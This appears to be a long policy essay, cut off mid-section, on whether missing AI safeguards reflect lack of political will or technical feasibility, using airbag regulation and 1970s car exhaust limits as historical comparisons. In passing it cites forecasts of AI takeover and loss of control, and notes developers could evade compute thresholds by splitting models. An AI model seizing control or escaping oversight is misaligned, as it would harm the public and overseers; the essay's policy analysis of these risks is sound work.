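# Political will and technical feasibility in AI regulation: why governments that can build safeguards often do not

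## The claim, and how to tell what is holding a safeguard back

AI regulation consists of the laws, standards and official guidance that governments use to try to limit the harms of artificial intelligence. Most of it is recent. The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024; the United States has relied on executive orders, state laws and voluntary promises by companies; China has separate rules for recommendation algorithms and for synthetic media. Much of the debate concerns safeguards, which are devices, tests or procedures that prevent or limit harm from a technology. Examples include testing a model for dangerous abilities before its release, requiring accidents to be reported, and checking where exported chips have ended up.

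Many of the safeguards that researchers and campaigners want for AI are not in force, and people who work on AI policy disagree about why. Some say the tools already exist but governments lack the will to require them. Others say the tools are not ready, or that no agency has the staff to apply them. The answer affects whether money and effort should go to persuading governments, developing tools or hiring staff.

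The same dispute arose over older technologies. American regulators and carmakers fought over airbags for nearly thirty years and over exhaust limits for about ten. Diplomats argued for decades about whether anyone could detect a secret nuclear test. Biologists have long known how to screen orders for dangerous DNA. These cases can be compared with four disputes over AI: tracking exported chips, testing the most capable models, the EU's rules for high-risk systems, and checking an international limit on AI development.

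### The argument from political will

In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, published in mid-2026, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs the AI safety think tank CeSIA, argues that good practices for reducing AI risk already exist but companies under competitive pressure do not follow them. In Segerie's view, governments do not force them to, because few of the people who write and enforce policy believe there is a catastrophe to prevent. A shorter version appears on the Effective Altruism Forum as *The bottleneck is political will, not research*.

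For the first part of this, Segerie points to SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. The best company, Anthropic, scored 35%. An imaginary company that copied the best practice found anywhere in the industry would have scored 59%. The 24-point difference supports Segerie, because it comes from practices that at least one company has managed and others could copy. The remaining 41 points are for things no company had done, and the score doesn't show whether they are difficult or companies just don't want to do them. Segerie also quotes Buck Shlegeris of the research group Redwood Research, who thinks that roughly 40 measures, none of them very difficult, would remove much of the problem if companies had the time and will to carry them out. Segerie limits the point to present and near-future models. He grants that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, that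 is, to make a system far more capable than people reliably do what people intend.

The second part is about belief. Segerie sorts policymakers into four levels: aware that serious people see a large problem, convinced that there is one, actively working on it, and willing to push for action even at some sacrifice. He guesses from experience, without a survey, that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk from AI. He has a count for the US Congress, where 40 members, about 7%, have publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control over it. He places roughly three members at the highest level.

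Three figures carry his charge that the field neglects persuasion, and all three need some care.

He writes that the United States has about 3.6 AI safety researchers for every advocate. The number comes from a 2025 estimate by Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, who put the totals at 202.5 full-time research posts and 55.75 advocacy posts. The Center is a Washington advocacy group that had itself struggled for funding. The estimate covers only people who work on AI governance, a narrower group than "AI safety" suggests, and it depends on one person's judgement of who is a researcher and who is an advocate.

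Segerie searched 1,534 written submissions to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI governance for exact strings and found "takeover" in one and "cyber" in 518. A reader who had a language model classify every submission found that 108 (7%) raised loss of control or something similar. Segerie added the correction and kept a narrower claim, that fewer than 1% mention extinction or humanity permanently losing power.

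The third figure is that industry had seven times as many meetings on AI with the European Commission in 2023 as civil society did. It comes from *Byte by byte* (2023) by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. Of 97 meetings that senior Commission officials held on AI, 84 were with companies and trade associations, 12 with civil society and one with academics. The imbalance extends beyond AI. Transparency International EU's *New data, more corporate access?* found that 16% of the current Commission's meetings on all subjects were with civil society.

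Meetings measure access, but influence is harder to show. Corporate Europe Observatory's best evidence of influence is the order of events. In March 2023 the European Parliament's two lead negotiators proposed treating systems like ChatGPT as high-risk. Members registered 67 meetings on AI that month, more than in any other, and the Parliament later settled on lighter duties. This is consistent with successful lobbying, but also with members having doubts of their own. The conservative Axel Voss, for example, thought the proposal would cover many activities that carry no risk.

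Segerie would like to see at least one advocate per researcher, perhaps three. He writes that he has "skin in this game", since he runs a think tank that does the work he wants funders to pay for, and he asks readers to discount his view accordingly.

To gauge how much more political will would help, he borrows an estimate from Ryan Greenblatt, also of Redwood Research, who put the chance of an AI takeover at about 45% if the world goes on roughly as now and about 7% under a strong international agreement with a slowdown. Greenblatt has since raised the second number to about 19%. These are one forecaster's judgements, and the size of the revision alone is a reason not to rely on them.

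Together, the figures are decent evidence of inattention, but they don't show whether attention would have produced the safeguards. Segerie acknowledges that some policymakers have had the conversation and dismissed it, and even a convinced minister may find that no one can write a workable rule.

### The argument from feasibility

*The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a Stanford policy brief by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2023), examines that last possibility. They asked whether anyone could carry out four remedies then popular in Washington. Disclosure would require developers to publish facts about their systems, and registration would require them to report to a regulator. Licensing would require them to get permission before building or deploying a system. Auditing would require someone else to verify that they followed the rules.

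Some of the obstacles they found are technical. A Senate proposal of the time referred to watermarks, hidden marks that identify AI output, which might not yet be possible for text. A rule that covers only the most capable models needs a threshold, and if the threshold is an amount of computing power, a developer can train several models just below it and combine their answers. Other obstacles are institutional. A licensing agency would take months or years to set up. Federal agencies had struggled even to list their own uses of AI, and fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs took government jobs. Auditors paid by the company they audit might approve anything. Guha and colleagues added that some goals conflict, which neither better technology nor more hiring can fix. For example, an agency that collects little personal data protects privacy but lacks the demographic data it needs to check for discrimination.

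*Position* (Reuel, Soder and colleagues, 2024), a paper calling for more technical research and talent in AI governance, compared what official texts from the EU, the United States and China assumed with what the tools available at the time could do. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and its developer must then notify the Commission. Companies can comply with that rule, but nobody had a way to verify from outside whether a large training run was under way, so enforcement depended on developers reporting honestly. Both the EU and the United States wanted models tested for dangerous abilities, but many of the risks had no test, and researchers were unsure what the existing tests measured.

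On staffing, they give an example from aviation. Engineers at the US Federal Aviation Administration did not fully understand the flight-control software later implicated in the Boeing 737 crashes. The software was treated as low-risk and was not examined more closely, though limited resources and industry pressure also contributed.

Both documents describe conditions in 2023 and 2024, and the tools have changed since. The follow-up research agenda, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), repeats that the tools for carrying out policy are often lacking and lists the gaps as projects. Daniel Ho, one of the Stanford brief's authors, has continued to work on the institutional side. In November 2026 Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, published a brief he co-wrote on how agencies can evaluate AI tools in high-stakes public services.

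The two camps disagree less than one would expect, because they mostly have different safeguards in mind. Segerie complains that companies seldom report incidents, and Guha and colleagues recommend incident reporting because it needs few technical or institutional resources, so there is no dispute about whether that safeguard is feasible. In 2024, however, there was no method for detecting a secret training run, and political will could not have supplied one. Whether the obstacle is will or feasibility therefore has to be asked of each safeguard at a given date.

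The source of an objection also matters. When the EU considered requiring developers of foundation models (large models that others adapt to many uses) to summarise the copyrighted material in their training data, Corporate Europe Observatory found that Google called the duty "unnecessary and difficult to implement" and Microsoft called it "disproportionate and burdensome". Only "difficult to implement" is a claim about feasibility. The other objections are about whether the duty is worthwhile, and a company that would have to pay for it is not the best judge of that.

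### Feasibility, will and capacity

"Feasible" covers at least three different situations, and arguments about safeguards often slide from one to another.

1. Someone has shown the safeguard working in a prototype. Reuel and colleagues mention models that would destroy themselves if stolen, an idea that was nowhere near ready for use.
2. The safeguard works at scale and at a known cost. A threshold on training computation belongs here, since developers can count the operations.
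3. It holds up against people who try to cheat it. The same threshold fails here if a developer can split one large model into several smaller ones.

The grade a safeguard must reach depends on who will be subject to it. A rule for firms that mostly intend to comply can do a lot of good at the second grade, but a treaty between rivals needs something close to the third. An opponent can therefore be right that people will get round a rule, even when that is no reason to reject it. A supporter can also demonstrate that a safeguard works without showing what it would cost.

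Political will is the readiness of those who can legally require a safeguard to do so and accept the downsides. It differs from Segerie's ladder, which is mainly about belief, because officials can believe in a danger and do nothing, or vote for a safeguard for reasons unrelated to the danger.

State capacity is the staff, money, expertise and legal powers that an agency needs to run a rule once it exists. Post, Raile and Raile (2010), in *Defining Political Will*, define will as the extent of committed support among key decision makers for a particular solution to a particular problem. They count capacity as part of will because a parliament that passes a law but gives nobody the means to apply it may only be pretending to act. That is a good reason, but anyone who wants to know whether will or capacity was missing has to measure them separately. Pedley (2024), in *Understanding Change as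 Politics not Political Will*, a guide for British development officials, repeats a useful distinction between wanting to act, being able to act (which is largely capacity), and facing pressure that makes inaction damaging.

### Removing one obstacle at a time

Economists who study poor countries met a similar problem some twenty years ago. A country that is not growing usually lacks many things at once, and listing them all doesn't show which to fix. In *Growth Diagnostics*, Ricardo Hausmann, Dani Rodrik and Andrés Velasco proposed looking for the binding constraint, the distortion whose removal would do most for growth. Rodrik argues in *Diagnostics Before Prescription* that economists should diagnose before recommending a remedy, because not all constraints bind equally.

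*Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth* (Santos and Hani, 2021) compares Ghana with Thailand. Ghana expanded its schools a great deal after 1970 while income per head stagnated, whereas Thailand expanded them less and saw income boom. Education was surely scarce in Ghana, but more of it did not bring growth, presumably because something else was scarcer. Santos and Hani therefore insist that nobody can identify a binding constraint by studying one factor alone.

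A safeguard usually either comes into force or does not, so its binding constraint can be defined more strictly as the one obstacle whose removal, with all else unchanged, would have brought it into force. An analyst can look for this obstacle by imagining each one removed while the others stay in place, and asking whether the outcome changes.

In an invented country, gas heaters sometimes poison people. Engineers have a valve that shuts off the gas in time. It costs €60 per heater, and some landlords would disable it. A law requiring it needs 51 votes in a parliament of 100, and 38 members are in favour. Checking the heaters would take 40 inspectors, and the ministry has 10.

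| The only change | Votes (51 needed) | Inspectors (40 needed) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38 | 10 | No law |
| Landlords can no longer disable the valve | 38 | 10 | No law |
| The ministry hires 30 inspectors | 38 | 40 | No law |
| 13 more members accept the €60 cost | 51 | 10 | A law, with a quarter of the inspectors it needs |
| The valve's price falls to €20, which wins over 17 members | 55 | 10 | A law, with a quarter of the inspectors it needs |

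A lack of votes is what stops the law. Landlords' cheating and the shortage of inspectors are both real problems, and opponents in parliament will cite them, but neither keeps the law from passing. Once it passes, the shortage of inspectors is what keeps valves out of heaters. The test is therefore worth running twice, once for whether a rule can pass and once for whether it can work.

In the last row, will and technology cannot be cleanly separated. Persuasion would get the law through, but so would a cheaper valve, because members who oppose the law at €60 will vote for it at €20. When either of two changes would have been enough, the diagnosis should include both. If the valve did not work and the votes were also missing, removing either obstacle alone would achieve nothing, so there would be no single binding constraint.

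Now suppose a family dies and, amid public anger, 60 members favour the law for six months. This is a policy window, a short period, often after a disaster or an election, in which a stalled measure can pass. Parliament can act if the valve is ready, but if it is only a prototype with no known price, the anger may fade before anyone can draft a rule. Segerie makes the related point that a crisis leads to regulation only where people already understand what it means. His example is Mythos, an Anthropic model whose appearance in 2026 made officials take AI-enabled hacking more seriously. The officials he met were concerned only about hacking, and some asked whether it was all hype.

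We can't rerun history, so real cases need substitutes for the test. The most useful is timing. If a rule followed soon after one obstacle was removed while the others remained, that obstacle was probably binding. Comparing countries also helps. If one government requires a safeguard and another with access to the same technology does not, the technology is unlikely to explain the difference, though a weaker regulatory agency may.

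### When "will" explains everything

Blaming a missing safeguard on a lack of political will risks circularity, because the safeguard's absence may be the only evidence that the will was lacking. Post and colleagues quote the political scientist Linn Hammergren's complaint that political will is "never defined except by its absence". Used that way, the term can be applied to any failure without explaining why it happened.

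Segerie comes close to making the claim untestable when he discusses enforcement. He expects that the AI Act may lead to no meaningful penalties, even for clear violations, unless politicians come to care more, and he cites the limited enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. That limited enforcement could be due to reluctant commissioners, too few investigators, or cases that take years to build. In a footnote, he gives another possible reason, that penalties can turn a working relationship with a company into a hostile one. If all of these count as missing political will, no evidence could count against the claim.

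The solution is to look for signs of political will that can be observed without knowing the outcome. Votes are the plainest sign, followed by whether the legislature funded the rule it passed. After those come staffing and whether officials met the law's deadlines. Post and colleagues would add whether the law contains sanctions that could work, and whether its sponsors chose a remedy they knew to be ineffective.

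These signs need to be read together, because some of them could indicate a lack of either will or capacity. If an agency has money and staff but still misses a deadline by years, it seems that the agency or its superiors are unwilling to act. If it asked for staff and did not get them, the legislature is the likely obstacle. If it has money for posts but cannot fill them because the people it needs earn far more elsewhere, it has a capacity problem that political support alone will not solve.

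### Five explanations for a missing safeguard

If votes were the obstacle, we know where the process stopped but not why. The literature and the participants together offer five possible explanations.

One obstacle is concentrated costs and diffuse benefits. A few firms would pay heavily for the safeguard and organise against it, while the millions of people who would each gain a little safety mostly do not organise.

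Governments may also fear losing to a rival. A country or company worries that if it accepts a burden alone, competitors will use the delay to get ahead. Each therefore waits for the others, even if all would prefer that everyone accepted the burden.

Governments also get little credit for preventing harm, because nobody can point to an accident that did not happen. Pedley describes a Ghanaian district where the chief executive, who was competing for a parliamentary nomination, preferred new classroom blocks to "invisible" work on accountability, and teachers kept missing school.

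Weak capacity can hold a safeguard back before any vote, because legislators hesitate to pass a rule they expect an agency to implement badly. It can also hold the safeguard back after the rule passes, when the agency does implement it badly.

The last possible explanation is honest disagreement over whether the safeguard's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Dean Ball, an American AI policy writer, takes the prospect of superintelligence fairly seriously but still prefers light regulation, because he expects hasty rules to lock in mistakes and distrusts the government that would write them. Segerie thinks he and Ball disagree mainly about how likely a catastrophe is.

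## Airbags in American cars, 1969 to 1998

An airbag is a cushion folded into a car's steering wheel or dashboard. When a sensor detects a crash, an igniter sets off pellets based on a chemical called sodium azide, which burn into nitrogen gas and fill the bag. The bag then deflates as it slows the person who hits it. There is very little time for this. NHTSA's *Final Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1984) describes a simulated 30 mph crash in which the bag began to fill after 14 thousandths of a second and was full after 35. (NHTSA, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, is the federal agency that writes car safety standards.)

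Regulators became interested in airbags because most Americans did not wear seat belts. A 1967 rule, Standard 208, required belts in new cars, but as late as 1983 only 14% of drivers wore them, according to NHTSA's 2010 review, *Special Crash Investigations*. The government therefore turned to "passive restraints", which protect people without requiring them to do anything. The main types were the airbag and the automatic belt, which is fixed to the door and wraps around the occupant as the door closes.

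### When the airbag became workable

Inventors filed the first airbag patents in 1952, and by 1968 the prototypes were good enough to interest the federal government. In 1970 General Motors (GM) told the government that all its cars would have airbags by 1975. *Passive Restraint Systems; The Bag and the Belt*, a chapter of a 1982 paper for Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, reports that by 1973 GM had cut its plans for 1974 and 1975 from a million airbag-equipped cars to 150,000. The company eventually built about 10,000, all of them large, in model years 1974 to 1976, and then stopped, citing weak demand. GM officials later acknowledged that the company had done little to promote them.

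By 1979 the cars with airbags had covered more than 700 million miles, with 5 deaths and 62 moderate to critical injuries, half the 10 deaths and 124 injuries expected without airbags. The difference in deaths is weak evidence, because chance alone would produce five or fewer about 7% of the time even if the airbags were useless. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the difference in injuries, but the expected numbers are estimates, and people who pay extra for an airbag may drive more carefully. The airbags are known to have failed in two of the roughly 200 cases where they should have deployed, once because a mechanic had disconnected the system.

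By about 1976 the airbag worked in large cars and could be mass-produced, though its cost was disputed. Small cars were harder because they crumple over a shorter distance, so the bag must fill faster and with more force. In 1984 NHTSA saw no technical reason why a small car could not have an airbag, but expected that carmakers might need up to five years to design and test one.

### The test dummy and the interlock, 1969 to 1974

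In the Supreme Court's opinion in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm Mut. Auto. Ins. Co.*, Justice Byron White (1983) counted about 60 official notices in the history of the passive-restraint rule. The Department of Transportation had the power to regulate from the start, because a 1966 law directed it to issue safety standards that were practicable and stated in objective terms. In 1969 it proposed to require passive restraints from January 1972. The obstacle then was technical, since nobody had yet sold a car with an airbag. Limits on car exhaust would soon also be set before the technology to meet them was ready. The department wrote passive protection into Standard 208 in 1970, and in 1972 it set August 1975 as the date for full protection of everyone in the front seat.

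Carmakers sued, and in *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, found enough evidence to justify requiring passive restraints but objected to the crash-test dummy. The law required an objective test, and the court held that the standard did not specify the dummy precisely enough to provide one. A car might pass in the maker's laboratory and fail in the government's. The court sent the matter back to NHTSA, which told Senator Warren Magnuson that the dummy had become its main concern. For a time, the test was the main obstacle to the requirement. The carmakers were right about the dummy, but better engineering could fix it, and the ruling gave no reason to think that airbags did not work.

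In the meantime the department had let carmakers choose between passive restraints and ordinary belts with an "ignition interlock" for cars built between August 1973 and August 1975. The interlock kept the car from starting until the occupants had buckled up, and most carmakers chose it. Drivers hated it, and in 1974 Congress forbade any standard that required it or accepted it as a way to comply. Congress also banned continuous seat-belt buzzers and gave itself a veto over any future standard that carmakers could meet with something other than belts.

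The seat belt interlock was technically feasible and would have greatly increased belt use if drivers had tolerated it, but the public would not accept it. The backlash also set back the airbag, even though it requires no action from the driver, because officials now expected the public to resent any device the government imposed.

### The same airbag under three secretaries, 1976 to 1981

In December 1976, William Coleman, President Ford's transportation secretary, found passive restraints technologically and economically feasible, and thought that airbags in all cars would probably save over 12,000 lives a year. He suspended the requirement anyway because he expected widespread public resistance. Instead, he negotiated a trial in which Ford Motor Company would build 140,000 cars with airbags and GM would build 300,000.

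Within months his successor, Brock Adams, dropped the trial and issued a mandate requiring passive restraints in large cars from model year 1982 and in all cars by 1984. Congress did not use its veto, and an appeals court upheld the rule in 1979. Airbag technology had stayed the same between December 1976 and mid-1977 while the secretary changed. Few historical cases come so close to removing one obstacle while leaving the rest in place, and this one suggests that the decisive obstacle was the executive's lack of will.

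Cost also mattered, but estimates varied widely. In 1981 dollars, GM's estimate of the price to buyers went from about $300 to more than $600. A leaked Ford memorandum suggested $425 to $1,150, while the same source put the manufacturing cost at both companies at about $140. The Office of Technology Assessment's chapter put the price at $250 to $425 and quoted the economist William Nordhaus, who observed that a company hoping to defeat a rule has reason to estimate high. But some of the variation reflected production volume, because airbags are much cheaper to make in bulk. GM expected a price of $1,100 if it made 100,000 and $650 to $700 if it made 400,000. A company that installed airbags alone would therefore face the highest price, and a rule for all companies would lower it.

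In 1981 Andrew Lewis, President Reagan's first transportation secretary, reopened the question, citing the car industry's troubles. The 1977 rule let manufacturers choose their restraint, and NHTSA had assumed that 60% of new cars would get airbags. By 1981 manufacturers planned to put automatic belts in about 99%, and owners could unhook most of these belts and leave them unhooked. By NHTSA's 1984 figures, an automatic belt added about $51 to the cost of owning a car, against $364 for a full set of front airbags. The agency doubted that spending a billion dollars on detachable belts would achieve much, so it rescinded the rule in October 1981.

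The evidence on those belts was mixed. Observers found that about 80% of drivers wore belts in Volkswagen Rabbits with automatic belts, compared with 32% in other Rabbits, but the automatic version came with an interlock that the government could no longer require. The agency therefore had a fair case against detachable belts but none against airbags, which it still described as sound and effective. The 1982 paper *Mandatory Passive Restraint Systems in Automobiles* points out the irony that car buyers, a large but unorganised group, seemed to prefer airbags to the belts they were about to get.

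### The court, the compromise and the statute, 1983 to 1991

Insurers were one organised group that stood to gain from airbags, because they pay for crash injuries. State Farm and an insurers' trade association took the agency to court, and in June 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that the rescission was arbitrary. Justice White reasoned that if detachable belts were the problem, the agency could have disallowed them and required airbags, but its explanation did not discuss that option. All nine justices agreed on this point, though four thought the agency had adequately explained its doubts about detachable belts.

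The Court did not order airbags. The agency could still rescind the rule again, but it would have to give better reasons, which made inaction harder. The department asked for comments and received more than 7,800.

NHTSA's 1984 analysis compared the options. The ranges reflect uncertainty about how well each device protects people.

| Option, once in all cars or all states | Lives saved per year | Lifetime cost per car |
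|---|---|---|
| Front airbags, nobody wearing a lap belt | 3,780 to 8,630 | $364 |
| Automatic belts, 20% use | 520 to 980 | $51 |
| Automatic belts, 70% use | 5,030 to 7,510 | $51 |
| Laws requiring people to wear ordinary belts, 70% use | 5,920 to 7,510 | No new equipment |

Belt laws could thus do about as much as airbags with equipment that cars already had, so opponents of the mandate had a serious argument. But only the states could pass such laws.

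In July 1984 Secretary Elizabeth Dole combined a passive restraint mandate with an incentive for states to pass belt laws. Passive restraints would go into 10% of cars in model year 1987, 25% the next year, 40% the year after, and all cars built from September 1989, unless states with two-thirds of the population had by then passed belt laws. A car that protected people with something other than belts counted as one and a half cars towards the early quotas. The mandate would take effect if the states did nothing, which made it an early example of a deadline with an automatic consequence. Many states did pass belt laws, but not in the form and time needed to cancel the mandate, so the country ended up with both. The compromise overcame the last political obstacle by offering opponents of the mandate an alternative, belt laws, that also saved lives.

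The rule still allowed automatic belts. Congress ended that option in 1991 by requiring airbags for the driver and front passenger in all cars built after September 1997 and in light trucks a year later. Little resistance remained by then. Chrysler had made driver airbags standard in all its 1990 cars, and registrations of vehicles with passenger airbags rose from 1.3 million in model year 1993 to 10 million in model year 1995, well before the deadline.

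### What the delay cost

By January 2009 airbags had saved an estimated 28,244 lives, according to NHTSA's *Counts of Frontal Air Bag Related Fatalities and Seriously Injured Persons* (2009). The 1984 forecast that airbags would save 3,780 to 8,630 lives a year provides a starting point for a rough estimate of the lives lost to delay. It assumed that an airbag cuts the risk of death by 20% to 40%, but later crash data showed that airbags cut the risk for drivers by 11% across all crashes. Scaled to 11%, the forecast falls to between 2,100 and 2,400 lives a year, which is also roughly the number of lives that airbags in one model year of cars would save over the cars' time on the road.

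The 1977 rule would have covered all new cars by model year 1984. Driver airbags became common only in the early 1990s and passenger airbags around 1994, so the equivalent of eight to ten model years of cars lacked airbags. Multiplying gives roughly 17,000 to 24,000 deaths over the lives of those cars. This assumes a rule that required airbags, since most manufacturers would have fitted belts under the 1977 rule as written. The estimate would be higher if it started from the 1975 date in the 1972 rule, but airbags for small cars were not ready then.

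With Coleman's figure of 12,000 lives a year, the same calculation would give about 100,000 lives, a total that the airbag's actual performance does not support. The sceptics were right that officials knew less than they claimed. Congress's auditors, the GAO, warned in *Passive Restraints for Automobile Occupants* that real-world data were too limited for a reliable estimate. A 1976 GM study had put the reduction in injuries at 6% to 20%, and NHTSA had replied that the data supported 30% to 60%. The 11% reduction in deaths found later suggests that GM's estimate was closer, although injuries and deaths are different measures.

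### The people airbags killed

First-generation airbags also killed people who would otherwise have survived their crashes. By January 2009 NHTSA had confirmed 296 such deaths, of 191 children, 92 drivers and 13 adult passengers. About a third of the drivers were women no taller than 5 feet 2 inches, who tend to sit close to the wheel.

Passenger airbags were most dangerous in the first few inches of their path, where they moved fastest. A baby in a rear-facing seat had its head right beside the bag, and an unbelted child slid towards it when the driver braked. Of the 183 children killed by passenger airbags, 138 were unrestrained or badly restrained, 29 were in rear-facing seats, and eight were wearing a lap and shoulder belt.

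Airbags saved lives overall, but the benefits were uneven. In November 1996 NHTSA credited them with saving 1,500 drivers and 164 passengers. By then they had killed 19 drivers, as well as 31 children and one adult on the passenger side. *An Evaluation of the 1998-1999 Redesign of Frontal Air Bags* (Kahane, 2006) reports that airbags raised the overall risk of death for children aged 12 and under.

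The government's test was partly responsible. Standard 208 required the bag to protect an unbelted adult dummy when the car hit a barrier at 30 mph, so manufacturers built bags that could stop a large unbelted man. That made some sense when hardly anyone wore a belt, but by the mid-1990s most people did.

NHTSA knew of the danger when it issued the 1984 rule. GM had raised it, and the agency's analysis that year compared the airbag to a drug with side effects for some children. The analysis also listed remedies, including an inflator with two levels of force and a seat sensor costing less than $10, with an estimate of two to five years to bring them to production. The rule required none of them. The agency concluded that the benefits far outweighed the risk, which was true of the population as a whole.

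Once the deaths mounted, regulators and manufacturers acted quickly. NHTSA and its partners urged parents to put children in the back seat. In March 1997 the agency let manufacturers replace the unbelted barrier test with a gentler sled test, and they used it for nearly all new vehicles by the start of model year 1999. Peak airbag pressure fell by an average of 13%, and the bags filled more gradually. Kahane compared old and new airbags over the same calendar years and found that the new ones had an 83% lower rate of child deaths caused by airbags and no significant loss of protection for adults. In 1998 Congress ordered a further generation of airbags, which can adjust their force or stay folded when a child is in the seat.

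Earlier adoption would probably have exposed the danger to children sooner, but also made it worse. Between 1990 and 1997 passenger airbags killed about 0.9 children per million vehicle-years. At that rate GM's 10,000 cars would have produced less than a tenth of a death in ten years, too few to reveal the pattern. *Restraint Performance of the 1973-76 GM Air Cushion Restraint System* (1988) did offer a hint, finding that many of the serious injuries in those cars came in mild or moderate crashes, possibly because people were too near the bag. If all 440,000 cars in Coleman's trial had carried passenger airbags, the trial might have shown about four child deaths in a decade. A national mandate would have produced more than four within a year or two.

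Those deaths would have come when fewer people wore belts and more children rode unrestrained. If ten million cars a year had carried unmodified airbags for ten years, the airbags would have killed about 440 children at the 1990s rate, and perhaps twice as many given those habits. They would have saved far more people, at least 17,000, and a phase-in that began with large cars would have given engineers time to respond. But most of those killed would have been children, while most of those saved would have been adults, many of whom could have protected themselves by wearing belts. Congress had outlawed the interlock because it annoyed drivers, and it might well have done the same to airbags once children died.

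## Car exhaust limits set before the technology existed, 1970 to 1981

On 31 December 1970, while the Department of Transportation was still arguing with carmakers about airbags, Congress amended the Clean Air Act to set exhaust limits that no car on sale could meet. Petrol engines emit carbon monoxide, which is poisonous, as well as unburned hydrocarbons and nitrogen oxides, which react in sunlight to form smog. Hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide from new cars had to fall by 90% from their 1970 levels by model year 1975, and nitrogen oxides by 90% from their 1971 level by 1976. The limits came to 0.41 grams per mile for hydrocarbons, 3.4 for carbon monoxide and 0.4 for nitrogen oxides. A car had to stay within them for five years or 50,000 miles, and its maker could be fined up to $10,000 for each car in violation.

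Economists call this a technology-forcing rule, meaning a legal requirement that existing products cannot yet meet, set to make industry develop technology that can. The National Academies' *Co-evolution of Technology and Emissions Standards* (2006) adds that the technology should at least have worked in an experiment or a pilot. The 1970 Act set a level of performance and left the method to the carmakers.

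Earlier rules had required only technology that already existed. In the 1950s a Los Angeles County supervisor, Kenneth Hahn, wanted to require emission controls on cars sold there, but the county's lawyers advised that he could not until a satisfactory device was on the market. Federal officials worked under a similar restriction after 1965. This gave carmakers a reason not to develop such a device, since they might then be required to fit it. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest carmakers for conspiring to delay emission controls. They settled, and that year the industry promised at the White House to meet clean-car goals by 1980. Congress brought the date forward. Senator Edmund Muskie, the Act's chief sponsor, warned that industries would be "asked to do what seems to be impossible at the present time".

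### The converter and its fuel

Carmakers could build on earlier work. Engineers at Engelhard, a precious-metals company, had already made a catalytic converter to clean the exhaust of forklift trucks by putting platinum on a ceramic honeycomb, according to Invention & Technology's *Doing The Impossible*. As exhaust flows over the hot metal, hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide combine with oxygen to form water and carbon dioxide. The metal speeds up the reaction without being used up, so a converter can last for years.

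Refiners added a lead compound to petrol to raise its octane rating, but lead in the exhaust ruins a catalytic converter by settling on the metal catalyst and keeping the gases from reaching it. Limits on car exhaust therefore forced a change in petrol as well. In January 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published a rule to make petrol with no more than 0.05 grams of lead per gallon generally available by July 1974. Chrysler predicted that refining without lead would add 4 cents to the price of a gallon. A better-documented consultants' study put the extra production cost at less than a quarter of a cent. *Policy Evolution Under the Clean Air Act* traces the wider phasedown of lead in American petrol to the need to protect converters.

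The first converters did little about nitrogen oxides, which have to lose oxygen to become harmless, whereas carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons have to gain it. A "three-way" catalyst can treat all three at once, but only if the engine keeps air and fuel in almost exact balance. That takes an oxygen sensor in the exhaust and a computer that adjusts the fuel, which cars did not have in 1970.

### Whether the technology was "available"

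The Act allowed the EPA to postpone the 1975 limits once, for one year. A company had to show that it had tried in good faith to meet the limits and that effective technology was not available. The EPA also had to find that a delay was essential to the public interest, and it could not grant one if the National Academy of Sciences had concluded that the technology was available.

Chen, Abeles and colleagues (2004) found in *Analysis of Auto Industry and Consumer Response to Regulations and Technological Change* that carmakers publicly complained more about cost than about feasibility. Ernest Starkman of GM told a Senate hearing in 1972 that such strict limits did not appear necessary to protect health. Neither objection was sufficient grounds for a postponement by itself. Volvo and four American manufacturers applied for one that spring, arguing that the technology was not available.

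The EPA's first administrator, William Ruckelshaus, turned them down in May 1972. He had data on about 500 test cars, of which only one had met the limits and none had run for 50,000 miles. His staff therefore took each maker's emissions at 4,000 miles and multiplied them by a factor for wear. For Ford, the hydrocarbon factor averaged 0.80, which implied that the car would get cleaner with age, while the National Academy used 2.5. A car emitting 0.30 grams at 4,000 miles would therefore pass at 0.24 grams using the EPA's factor but fail at 0.75 using the Academy's. For GM, which had done little testing of the most promising catalyst, the EPA took the emissions of a car with no converter and calculated how much a converter would have removed, using results mostly from Fords.

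The American companies appealed, and in February 1973 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled for them in part. Judge Harold Leventhal (1973) accepted in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* that the EPA could rely on a forecast. But the only direct evidence was the carmakers' own tests, which were mostly failures, so he held that the agency had to show its forecast was reliable and had not done so. The court gave the EPA 60 days to decide again but did not order a postponement.

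The judges also considered whether wrongly refusing a delay would be worse than wrongly granting one. George Allen, an EPA official, had argued that the agency could relax the limits later if it wrongly refused a delay, but could not take back a delay it had wrongly granted. Leventhal replied that relaxing the limits late would punish whichever company had done best. Ford seemed to be ahead, and if it equipped its factories for the strict limits and the EPA then loosened them to rescue a slower rival, Ford would be selling cars that cost more and drove worse. The Academy expected a one-year delay to have only a small effect on total emissions, so the court thought that wrongly refusing one was the greater risk.

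Leventhal identified a serious problem for any forcing rule. If companies expect the regulator to excuse the slowest of them, being first may not be profitable.

### The compromise of April 1973

The evidence had improved by the time Ruckelshaus ruled again. Six GM cars had completed 50,000 miles, and three still met the limits. The U.S. Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973) gives his staff's new estimates of the share of each company's sales that could pass. These were at least 93% at GM, 55% at Ford, 26% at American Motors and International Harvester, and none at Chrysler, with 66% for the industry as a whole. Two months earlier the court had worried about protecting Ford's lead, and now GM was far ahead, so outsiders evidently found it hard to tell how far each company had got.

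Ruckelshaus thought that converters worked but doubted that the industry could safely put them on ten million cars in their first year. GM and Ford had warned of production breakdowns, which he might have discounted. He gave more weight to two suppliers of catalyst parts, Walker Manufacturing and W. R. Grace, who gave similar warnings even though a delay would reduce their sales.

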